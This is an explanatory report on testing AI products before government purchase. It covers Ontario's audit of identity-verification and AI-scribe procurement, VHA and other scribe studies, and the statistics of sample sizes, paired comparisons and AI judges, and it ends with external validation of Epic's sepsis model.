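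The in-person option limits the harm from a wrongful rejection. The phased launch could also supply the missing evidence if the ministry records rejections by age and ethnic group and decides in advance what rate would stop the launch. The ministry also said in its reply that it now depends less on vendor testing because it grounds AI systems in approved data sources. That may help a chatbot, but it is hard to see how it would help software that compares faces.

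The Ontario audit also criticised a tender for AI scribes, which draft notes of medical visits, for relying on self-attestation, meaning signed statements from vendors that nobody checked. Other governments have similar gaps. *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (McConvey, 2026) describes an official British report that found shortcomings in demographic testing among digital identity providers. By contrast, the US Department of Homeland Security's RIVR programme runs identity-document software on genuine and counterfeit documents and measures the error rates independently (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS's RIVR*).

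### Seven questions to ask about "90% accuracy"

One sheet in the Carnegie Mellon study included the claim "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose the product is a chatbot that answers residents' questions about city services. The figure means very little until the vendor has answered seven questions.

1. What were the test cases? If 900 of 1,000 questions were about opening hours and 100 were about eligibility for benefits, the chatbot could score 90% while getting every benefits question wrong.
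2. Who chose them, and had the developers seen them? If the developers had already used the same questions to improve the chatbot, it will probably do worse on new ones.
3. What counted as a correct answer, and who decided? An answer that names the right office but leaves out the deadline might pass or fail. Another vendor in the study required answers to be correct and also to address exactly what the question asked, and it reported 79.5%. Its product could easily be the better of the two.
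4. Which cases did the vendor exclude or pass to a person? If the chatbot passed 300 of 1,000 questions to staff and got 630 of the other 700 right, its score would be 90%, but it would have dealt correctly with only 63% of the questions. Passing on hard questions may be wise, but the city has to pay the staff who answer them.
5. Which version did the vendor test? An update can change the results, including an update to another company's model inside the product.
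6. How well does the alternative do on the same cases? A score of 90% is poor if the city's staff get 97% right, and good if the current website leads people to the right answer 70% of the time.
7. What is the margin of error? If the chatbot got 45 of 50 questions right, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from 79% to 96%. For 900 of 1,000 it runs from 88% to 92%. The interval allows for luck in the draw of questions, but not for a biased choice of them.

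The version matters in Ontario too. In 2026 Interac announced that it was upgrading its document verification service with technology from another company, Incode, with new features due from the third quarter, according to Biometric Update's *Interac deepens identity verification push with Incode partnership*. Incode says its technology improves how the service captures IDs and checks that the user is a live person. If Ontario uses the upgraded service, the reports from 2022 and 2023 describe an older product.

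A vendor could complete the whole FactSheet and still leave some of these questions unanswered. The form covers test data, test conditions and updates, but not excluded cases, what the system was compared with or the margin of error. An agency can add questions about those three at no cost.

Buyers need to check what a vendor's terms mean, as well as its numbers. The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024) uses "precision" to mean positive predictive value. The vendor that reported 79.5% also called its measure "precision", but meant something else.

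The guide gives 85% to 100% as a generally good range for accuracy but warns that the range depends on the use. The warning matters more than the range, because a program that never raises an alarm can score 99% when true cases are rare. The guide more helpfully suggests asking which kind of error is more common. Mistaking some deer for people is acceptable in software that counts hikers, because missing a hiker is worse for safety. A gunshot detector needs to avoid both missed shots and false alarms from fireworks.

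### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

Interac advertises that its technology allows it "to verify individuals with accuracy". No test result could prove this claim wrong, because the claim gives no accuracy rate and does not separate the two errors that matter, rejecting genuine users and accepting impostors.

A testable version might read as follows, with limits and sample sizes invented for illustration:

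> Version 4.1 will verify at least 97% of genuine applicants within two attempts, including at least 95% in each age and ethnic group, and will accept at most 1% of impostors. An outside laboratory will test it on 3,000 adults, recruited to match Ontario's population, who will use their own phones and valid ID. The laboratory will also make 1,000 attempts with counterfeit or borrowed ID. Neither Interac nor its suppliers will see the test cases beforehand. If a genuine applicant gives up or needs help from staff, the attempt counts as a rejection. Counter staff will check the same people and documents for comparison. The service meets a limit only if the whole 95% confidence interval falls within that limit.

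The separate limit for each group addresses the gap the auditor found, since a strong average could otherwise hide a high rejection rate in one group, such as people over 70. It may also require more than 3,000 people, because each group needs enough members for a narrow margin of error. Counting abandoned attempts as rejections prevents the vendor from improving its score by dropping people whose cameras or documents caused trouble. A vendor that thought the limits too strict could propose others, and the ministry would then at least know what error rates the vendor expected.

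## How should a live test be run so that its result counts?

Ontario's tender for AI scribes relied heavily on signed statements, but it also tested every bidder by having them turn the same two recorded conversations into medical notes. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, also tested AI scribes, using more recordings and stricter rating. Both buyers learned that the products made serious mistakes. But those mistakes hardly affected which products Ontario approved, and contract terms kept the VHA's researchers from reporting how each product did.

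### Ontario's two recordings

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, was drawing up a list of approved AI scribes that doctors, nurse practitioners and other health workers could buy. It sent each vendor recordings of two simulated conversations between a clinician and a patient. The vendors ran the recordings through their own systems, where the evaluators couldn't watch, and sent back the notes with a signed promise that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from two Ontario health organisations then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

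The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 products that won approval. All 20 had made errors:

- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

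These counts may make the products look better than they are. The promise covered only editing, so any vendor could have run a recording five times and submitted the best note without breaking the promise. The auditor does not allege that any vendor did this.

The counts also don't reliably show which products are better, because with only two recordings they depend heavily on particular words. If one conversation included a drug name that is hard to hear, that name alone could explain all 12 drug errors. The other eight products might have made errors on a third recording.

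### How a product could fail on accuracy and still win approval

Supply Ontario scored bidders out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371. The points were divided as follows.

| Criterion | Maximum | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including 10 points for bias | 130 | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
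| Willingness to accept the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Business matters, such as interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

The pass mark was 371 out of 530 points. A bidder with zero for security, accuracy and bias could still reach 530 − 93 − 20 − 10 = 407 points. The average approved vendor could have lost all 12 of its accuracy points and still passed with 393. A company with no presence in Ontario would have lost 159 points, so it needed a perfect score on everything else to pass.

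The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and setting a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores but refused to change the weights, which it considers appropriate given the mandatory requirements.

Minimum scores matter more than weights here. Suppose accuracy had been worth 106 points, a fifth of the total. A bidder that scored zero for accuracy could still have earned the other 424 points and passed. With a pass mark of 70%, a zero for accuracy rules out a product only if accuracy is worth more than 30% of the points, whereas a minimum score works at any weight. In its reply, Supply Ontario says the minimums will emphasise security and privacy, but does not mention accuracy.

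According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told reporters that the errors arose while the province was still reviewing the scribes, before doctors were using them. That is true, and such a test is meant to find errors before doctors rely on a product, but the province then approved all 20 products.

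Crawford also said that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). This protects patients only if doctors catch the errors. Ontario's guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are the most common errors in AI notes and are harder to spot than inventions, because the rest of the note still reads coherently. A doctor who may well notice a wrong drug would see nothing in the note to show that a remark about depression is missing.

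### Five recordings at the Veterans Health Administration

In a test published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, Ashok Reddy, a VHA physician in Seattle, and colleagues recorded five staged primary care visits with actors as the patients. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from the recordings, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters, six per note, then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

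The raters used a modified version of a standard questionnaire, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). The modified version scores ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from invented content, from 1 to 5 each, so totals run from 10 to 50. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a reprinted trade report, gives the average scores for all five visits.

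| Visit | Difficulty | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician wore masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient had an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Patient and clinician had accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

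The human notes scored higher in every case, although the gaps in the two visits with accents could have been due to chance. The AI notes were furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of 5 (HealthDay, 2026).

The back pain visit accounts for more than half of the total gap. Without it, the average gap falls from 8.6 points to 4.9. Noise is the likely cause, but only one recording was noisy, so nobody can separate the effect of the noise from that of the conversation. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether accents matter. Reddy and colleagues could have isolated the effect of noise by recording one conversation twice, in a quiet room and in a noisy one.

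A buyer would also want to know whether all 11 products did poorly with the noise. If six had scored the minimum of 10 and the other five had averaged 32.7, the overall average would still be 20.3. In that case the right advice would be to buy one of the five. But Reddy and colleagues could not interpret the results for specific vendors "given contractual limitations".

The results are also old. The recordings were part of a competition that the Department of Veterans Affairs ran from January to May 2024, according to Microsoft's *DAX Copilot—AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024). The products therefore probably wrote their notes in the first half of 2024, about two years before the study came out, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the scribes on sale today perform.

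The department has since adopted AI scribes widely. One of them, Abridge, had recorded nearly 400,000 visits there by late June 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported. A clinic considering Abridge can't learn from the published results whether Abridge was one of the 11 products or how it scored on the five visits.

Other VHA researchers ran a second test in February 2025, reported in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen specialists saw actors playing patients in a simulation centre while two AI scribes listened at the same time. Some visits included an interpreter, a family member or a noisy interruption. The specialists gave the notes an average of 36.2 out of 50. They complained of invented examination findings, and of a note that recorded that the patient had no allergies when nobody had asked.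 No human wrote notes for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 36.2 is good.

### Why other studies were kinder to the AI notes

Two other studies with blinded raters reached more favourable conclusions. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, staged four patient visits taken from exams for Australian general practitioners. Four AI products averaged between 40 and 45 points out of 50, and the doctors' notes averaged 38. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.071), which is unsurprising with only 20 notes.

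Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, tested an AI scribe made by the US company Suki on recordings of 97 real visits. The physicians' notes scored slightly higher than the AI notes, at 4.25 against 4.20 out of 5. Raters found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, but still preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's note in 39%. Palm and colleagues describe the AI notes as comparable to those of physicians.

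The designs differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement.

| | Reddy and colleagues | Foo and colleagues | Palm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 5 staged, four of them with noise, masks or accents | 4 staged | 97 real |
| AI products | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| How people wrote the notes | From the recording | While seeing the patient | From the recording and a transcript |
| Human score against AI score | Higher in all five visits | Lower than all four products | Slightly higher |
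| Authors' ties | VHA staff among the authors; VHA funding | Two authors advise Lyrebird Health, a scribe vendor | Suki staff among the authors |

The comparator probably matters most. The Australian doctors had to question a patient, examine them and type at the same time. The VHA's note takers only had to listen and write, so their notes show how good a note could be, while the Australian notes are closer to what doctors produce on a working day. A buyer that wants to know whether a scribe would improve its records needs to compare the scribe's notes with everyday ones. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* also compared AI notes with clinicians' usual notes, in a real outpatient clinic. The AI notes scored higher, at 37.1 against 34.6 out of 40, but there were only 18 pairs.

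Human notes can also lose points for including details that aren't in the recording. One Australian doctor recorded a high body mass index when the conversation mentioned only weight. Another wrote down a liver function test after telling the patient "let's get some blood tests done". The raters counted both as inventions because, under the questionnaire, a note may include only what can be confirmed from the transcript. But the doctors may have been recording what they saw or intended.

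Sound quality matters too. Palm and colleagues left out recordings that were too poor to transcribe. That is reasonable for a study of how well software summarises speech, but it excludes the kind of visit in which the VHA's products did worst.

In the Suki study, a single doctor wrote all the human notes for each specialty, so the results partly measure that doctor's writing. The two raters in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the human notes 88% and 65% of the time, compared with 15% and 35% in cardiology.

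The researchers' employers are a reason to examine these choices closely. Both studies with vendor ties used conditions that helped the AI notes, intentionally or not. The VHA let people write without the pressure of a real visit, which helped the human-written notes, although it was looking for a scribe to buy and its staff had no obvious reason to make the products look bad. Three studies are too few to show how much of the difference is due to vendor ties.

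### A protocol for a live test

A buyer can combine the better parts of these tests. The steps below use AI scribes as the example, with limits invented for illustration.

1. **Set the pass marks before inviting bids.** The buyer decides which errors would rule a product out, such as a wrong drug in more than one note in 50, and sets a minimum for each important quality. A low price or a local office can't make up for missing a minimum. A ban on all errors would be unrealistic, since it would have eliminated every product on Ontario's list and probably many doctors. One alternative is to require no more serious errors than the buyer's own staff make on the same cases.

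2. **Write new cases and keep them from the vendors.** Clinicians script visits like those they see every week, and actors perform them. Vendors can have a sample recording to check that their equipment works, but not one from the test. The buyer should also retire its recordings afterwards. Ontario's bidders have had copies of both of theirs, so neither can serve as a held-out test again.

3. **Include hard cases and report them separately.** For a scribe, these might be a noisy room, an interpreter, a strong accent, or a patient who corrects the name of a drug halfway through. Recording some conversations with and without the difficulty shows how much harm it does. A separate result for each difficulty also lets a quiet suburban practice and a crowded emergency department draw different conclusions from the same test.

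4. **Fix the version and the settings.** The buyer writes down the version number, the note template and any other settings, and the vendor agrees to supply that configuration. Foo and colleagues used each product's default settings. This suits a small practice that will never change them, but may be unfair to a product that a hospital would customise.

5. **Run each case once and keep a log.** The buyer's staff start the products and save the first note from each. Every product can listen to the same visit, as in the Australian test, where each had its own laptop and microphone. If a product crashes or returns nothing, that counts as a failed note. One of the scribes in the VHA's second test had technical problems, but specialists often preferred the way it organised its notes when it worked. Its average of 33.1 points hides that difference, and a log would make it visible.

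6. **Have people do the same task.** Several staff members write notes under their normal working conditions, so that the result does not depend on one good or bad writer. If doctors will edit the AI drafts, the buyer should test the edited notes as well, and time the editing. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that the VHA study had not examined the edited note, which is the one that goes into the patient's record.

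7. **Hide the source of each note and give raters a checklist.** All notes get the same layout, with product names removed. Before the test, clinicians list the facts that each note must contain, such as the drug, the dose and the follow-up plan. Raters then mark errors against the list before giving an overall impression, since the Suki study shows that they can prefer notes with more inventions.

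8. **Apply the pass marks and publish the results by product.** The tender has to give the buyer this right, because a vendor has little reason to grant it after a bad result. The published results should include the version, the date, the products that failed and every breakdown.

Each rater should score all the notes for a case, including the human ones, because raters can differ greatly in strictness. In the Australian study, one rater gave the doctors' notes an average of 27 points and another gave them 46. One cardiology rater in the Suki study was also much harsher than the rest, but this did not distort the comparison because that rater had scored both notes for every visit.

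Securing the right to publish the results is the easiest step to overlook. Ontario's audit, both VHA studies and the Australian study omit the product names. Suki's scribe is the only one in these tests with a score published under its name, and Suki staff helped write that study.

Rating the notes takes most of the time. Thirty ten-minute recordings take five hours to play, no matter how many products are tested at once. But 20 products would produce 600 notes, and three raters who each spent ten minutes on every note would need 300 hours in total. A buyer can save time by first checking every note for a few serious errors, such as wrong drugs, and then fully rating only the notes from a shortlist of products. Fully rating four products and one set of human notes would take 75 hours.

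Recordings make the comparison fair, because every product and every person hears the same words, but even with more cases they can't show how a scribe changes the visit. A scribe records only what people say aloud, and specialists in the VHA's second test worried that they would have to narrate their examinations and sound robotic to patients. The effect can also be good. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* cites a simulation by Balloch and colleagues in which visits with an AI scribe were about 26% shorter. A buyer that cares about such effects can add a few staged visits in which its own doctors use the shortlisted products.

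The same steps can be used to test other AI systems, with different cases. A city buying a chatbot could write new questions about city services, including some misspelt or ambiguous ones, and compare the chatbot's answers with those of its counter staff.

### Would live demonstrations have fixed Ontario's test?

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario require live demonstrations in future AI purchases. Supply Ontario agreed but promised only to "consider" using them.

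A live demonstration would have closed one gap, because a vendor working in front of the evaluators could not run a recording several times and choose the best note, or correct a drug name before handing the note in. The province would not have had to rely on a signed promise.

Most of the other weaknesses would have remained. A product could still have passed with a score of zero for accuracy, and two recordings would still have been too few, because a scribe that makes a serious error in one note out of five has a 64% chance of making none in two notes.

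Live demonstrations could even make the ratings less reliable. Evaluators who watch a vendor know whose note they are reading, and a confident presenter may influence them. If the vendor also brings its own script and actors, the buyer loses control of the cases, and that control was one of the better features of Ontario's test.

Supply Ontario could avoid these problems by having its own staff operate the products and send the unlabelled notes to raters in another room. Vendors could attend to fix technical faults, with each intervention logged. Doctors could still see a separate demonstration to judge how easy the product is to use. Supply Ontario would also have to record many more visits to learn how often each product makes mistakes.

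## How many test cases does a buyer need?

Two recordings were too few to test Ontario's AI scribes. The number needed depends on what the province wanted to know. About 15 cases will usually expose a product that makes a serious error in one case out of five. Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases takes about 300, and telling two good products apart can take 1,000. A buyer can calculate these numbers using simple probability before inviting bids.

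### What a clean result proves

Let *p* be the chance that a system makes a serious error in any one case, and *n* the number of cases. If errors are independent, the system handles one case without a serious error with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 20%, the chance of no serious errors falls from 64% with two cases to about 4% with 14.

The buyer doesn't know *p*, so it has to work backwards from the result. Suppose the test found no errors. The highest error rate still worth worrying about is the one at which a clean result had only a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

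*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. The table gives exact limits, which are lower than the rule's estimates when there are few cases.

| Cases, all without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A test needs at least 299 cases with no errors to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate below 1%. If the system makes an error, the buyer can still support the claim but needs more cases, 473 with one error or 628 with two.

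Only cases in which the error could happen count towards *n*. To show that a screening system misses fewer than 5% of tumours, a hospital needs 59 patients with tumours, and the system has to catch them all. If 1% of patients have a tumour, the hospital would have to screen about 5,900 people to find 59. Taking the tumour cases from past records is much cheaper.

Some failure rates are too low for any test to establish. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. If a single failure could be disastrous, the buyer also needs limits on what the system can do, such as requiring a person to approve large payments.

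### Extra attempts and lucky winners

The calculations so far assume one attempt at each case. If a run succeeds with probability *s*, the best of *k* runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. A scribe that produces an acceptable note half the time has a 25% chance of passing two recordings with one attempt at each. With five attempts at each, which Ontario's test could not rule out, it has a 97% chance of producing at least one acceptable note for a given recording and a 94% chance of passing both.

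Buyers create a similar problem when they pick the top scorer. Suppose 20 vendors enter a test of 50 cases, and every product is right 80% of the time. The best score will be about 90% by luck, but the winning product will still be right only 80% of the time after the buyer adopts it. Buyers can correct for this by testing the finalists again on fresh cases and writing only the second score into the contract.

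### Jobs with many steps

An agent that processes a refund may have to find the order, check the policy, update the record and write to the customer. If a job has ten independent steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the job about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete 95% of jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Real steps are seldom independent. If the failures cluster in a few hard jobs, the agent will complete more than 60% of them. If an early mistake causes later ones, the 95% may be misleading, because it may come from steps that testers ran separately with correct inputs. A buyer who tests whole jobs and counts each as one case doesn't need to know how the steps affect each other.

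Rabanser and colleagues also rerun the tasks with reworded requests, failing tools and reordered data, and divide the new success rate by the original one. A customer may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and an agent that handles only one wording will do worse in use than in the test.

### When 100 notes are worth 34

Notes from the same clinician tend to be similar. For example, a scribe that makes errors because of one doctor's accent will make them in all of that doctor's visits. Let *m* be the number of notes from each clinician, and *ρ* the correlation between the scores of two notes from the same clinician, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Each note's score is correlated with the scores of *m* − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing the number of notes by this factor gives the number of independent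 notes that would produce an equally precise average.

If a test uses 100 notes, 20 from each of five clinicians, and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The test is then worth about 34 independent notes. Collecting more notes from the same five clinicians helps less and less, and the test can never be worth more than 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 independent notes. If 20 clinicians supplied five notes each, the 100 notes would be worth about 71 independent ones.

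The effect of related test cases on the margin of error can be much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the margin of error, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Repeated runs of one case form a cluster too. Ten runs on one recording show how consistent the scribe is on that recording, but they do not count as ten cases. In an example from Miller where the difficulty of questions is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut the variance by more than two thirds, but adding new questions can reduce it further.

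NIST, the US government's standards institute, makes a related distinction in AI 800-3, a 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation. NIST's *New Report* explains that benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A buyer nearly always wants generalized accuracy, because its future patients and customers will present cases that were not in the test. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error, since it has to allow for luck in the choice of questions.

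### Comparing two vendors on the same cases

Suppose two scribes, A and B, each write notes for the same 200 visits, and clinicians mark every note as acceptable or not.

| | B acceptable | B not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **A acceptable** | 150 | 18 |
| **A not acceptable** | 6 | 26 |

Product A scores 168 out of 200 (84%) and product B scores 156 (78%). If the buyer treats these as two separate tests, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight between equally good products, so it is weak evidence that A is better.

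The paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses the fact that both products were tested on the same visits. It sets aside the 176 visits on which they did equally well or badly, because those don't show which is better. Of the other 24, A won 18 and B won 6. If the products were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these visits, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 2% of the time. A is probably better, although the 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points.

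A buyer can't tell from the totals how often A and B failed on the same visit. If they had never done so, A would have won 44 visits and B 32, with the same scores of 84% and 78%. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time. A buyer therefore needs each vendor's result for every case, not just the averages. Free software can run the analysis, such as the Python library that *evalci* (2026) describes.

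The buyer can also estimate how many cases it needs. Let *d* be the share of cases on which the products are likely to differ, and *g* the smallest gap that would affect the purchase. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the products are equal,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) ÷ *g*².

If the two products differ on 12% of cases, detecting a 6-point gap between them takes about 250 cases, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,040. Miller reaches a similar figure for a 3-point gap, 969 questions, under different assumptions. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. A buyer that would choose the cheaper of two products if they were within 5 points should therefore not pay to measure a 3-point gap.

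Entering one product twice under different labels is also a useful check. If one entry clearly beats the other, something is wrong with the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of check, comparing two samples from the same model.

Official guidance supports this approach but leaves the number of cases to the evaluator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. It recommends using a calculation like the one above to choose the number, and varying the cases. NIST released AI 800-2, its guide to running benchmarks, as a draft for comment in January 2026. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff, though NIST also invited comments from procurement specialists in *Towards Best Practices for Automated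 Benchmark Evaluations*.

### Setting the pass mark and the stopping rule

A pass mark should reflect what errors cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scribe saves $4 of a clinician's time per note. Each extra wrong drug costs $300 on average and each extra missing detail costs $20, where "extra" means beyond what staff get wrong already. If *w* is the extra rate of wrong drugs and *o* the extra rate of omissions, the scribe is worth using when

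300*w* + 20*o* < 4.

A product with wrong drugs in 0.5% of notes and omissions in 10% costs $3.50 per note, so it passes. A product with wrong drugs in 1.2% and omissions in 5% costs $4.60 and fails, even though it makes far fewer errors overall. A single accuracy score would have wrongly ranked the second product higher. A buyer can set a separate limit for harms it would not accept at any price. Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

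A test can pass a bad product or fail a good one. Suppose the buyer will accept an error rate below 2%. If it requires 149 cases without an error, a product with an error rate of exactly 2% has only a 5% chance of passing, but a product with an error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance. A buyer that wants to avoid rejecting the 1% product needs a larger test that allows some errors. With 970 cases and up to 12 errors allowed, the product at 2% still has about a 5% chance of passing, and the product at 1% has an 82% chance.

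Before the test starts, the buyer has to decide when it will end. A product with a 2% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 149 cases without an error. If the vendor blames errors on glitches and the buyer agrees to restart the count up to four times, the chance that the product eventually passes rises to about 22%. Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem when comparing vendors. If two products are equally good, a buyer that checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first statistically significant lead has about a 14% chance of declaring a winner, compared with 5% if it checks only at the end.

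Testers can safely stop early and fail a product once it can no longer pass. In the 970-case test, that happens at the thirteenth error. If the vendor then repairs the fault, the repaired version needs a new test with new cases.

### Letting an AI model do the marking

Marking 970 notes takes a lot of clinicians' time, so a buyer may want an AI model to do it. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for the AI judge's mistakes. Clinicians first mark a small set of notes, which shows how often the judge flags a bad note (*t*) and how often it wrongly flags a good one (*f*). If the product's true error rate is *p*, the judge will flag a share of notes equal to

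*f* + (*t* − *f*) × *p*.

If the judge flags 90% of bad notes (*t*) and 5% of good ones (*f*), it would flag 6.7% of the notes from a product with a 2% error rate. The pass mark has to be lower than 6.7%, because the buyer has only estimated *t* and *f*. If those estimates come from 50 bad notes and 100 good ones, and the judge then marks 10,000 more, Feng and colleagues' formula puts the pass mark at about 3.2%. Even a perfect product would almost certainly fail, because the judge would flag about 5% of its notes. Clinicians could have passed the perfect product by marking 149 notes themselves. An AI judge is more useful when the buyer can tolerate a higher error rate, such as the 25% in one of Feng and colleagues' illustrations.

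The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also affect the scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring this variation made standard errors 53–70% too small in tests on safety and ideology. Adding more cases made the problem worse, because the stated margin of error kept shrinking while the judge's bias stayed the same. The International Network advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

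### Errors that more cases cannot fix

Human markers and answer keys can be wrong too. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 96%, while one that reproduces the key's mistakes scores 100%. Testing on ten thousand cases would only make this wrong ranking look certain. A second expert can answer the questions again without seeing the first expert's answers, starting with the cases that every product failed. The recheck should also include a random sample of the other cases, since a wrong reference answer can cause a product's wrong answer to be marked correct. The method in NIST's AI 800-3 can help identify suspicious questions because it estimates how hard each one is.

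A large test can also mislead if its cases are unrepresentative. Suppose an AI scribe writes acceptable notes for 98% of quiet visits and 70% of noisy ones, and 30% of a clinic's visits are noisy. Its true rate at that clinic is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 70% = 89.6%. A test on 10,000 quiet recordings would give about 98%, with a confidence interval from 97.7% to 98.3%, well above the clinic's true rate. A random sample of 300 of the clinic's own visits would give a much wider interval, about 86% to 93%, but one that includes the true rate.

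## Will the system work on the buyer's own cases?

Hospitals already hold many of the cases they need to test a system on their own patients, because past records show both what staff knew at the time and what happened to the patient later. They can use those records for local validation, then run a silent trial on live cases with the output hidden. The best-known example of what such tests can find comes from a warning system for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs.

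### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems makes the record software that more than half of US hospitals use. Its sepsis model uses each patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and its information sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

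Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. They reported sepsis in 2,552 stays, of which the model missed 1,709, and alerts (a score of 6 or more) in 6,971 stays. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

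| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 (12%) were right. On an average day, it flagged about 22 patients, two or three of whom had sepsis or would develop it. It never flagged another five who also had sepsis or would develop it.

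An alert is most useful when doctors have not yet noticed the problem. Only 183 of the 843 patients the model caught had not received antibiotics within three hours after the sepsis began. Staff would have had to examine 38 flagged patients to find one such patient. Healthcare Innovation adds that 60% of the patients the model missed did get timely antibiotics. These figures imply that the model flagged about 39% of the sepsis patients doctors treated in time, but only 21% of those they did not. Some cases may be easier for both doctors and software to detect, but the model may also have been picking up signs that doctors had already begun to act.

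### How a model can score well by following the doctors

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to how Epic had defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, and set the start of the illness at the point when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also used antibiotics as an input.

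Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture at 2 p.m., then orders antibiotics at 3 p.m. A model that uses the culture order as an input can raise its risk score at 2:15. If the test treats the antibiotic order as the start of sepsis, the model appears to be 45 minutes early, although the doctor suspected sepsis first. Someone watching a replay of this patient's record would see the score rise before treatment and might well be impressed.

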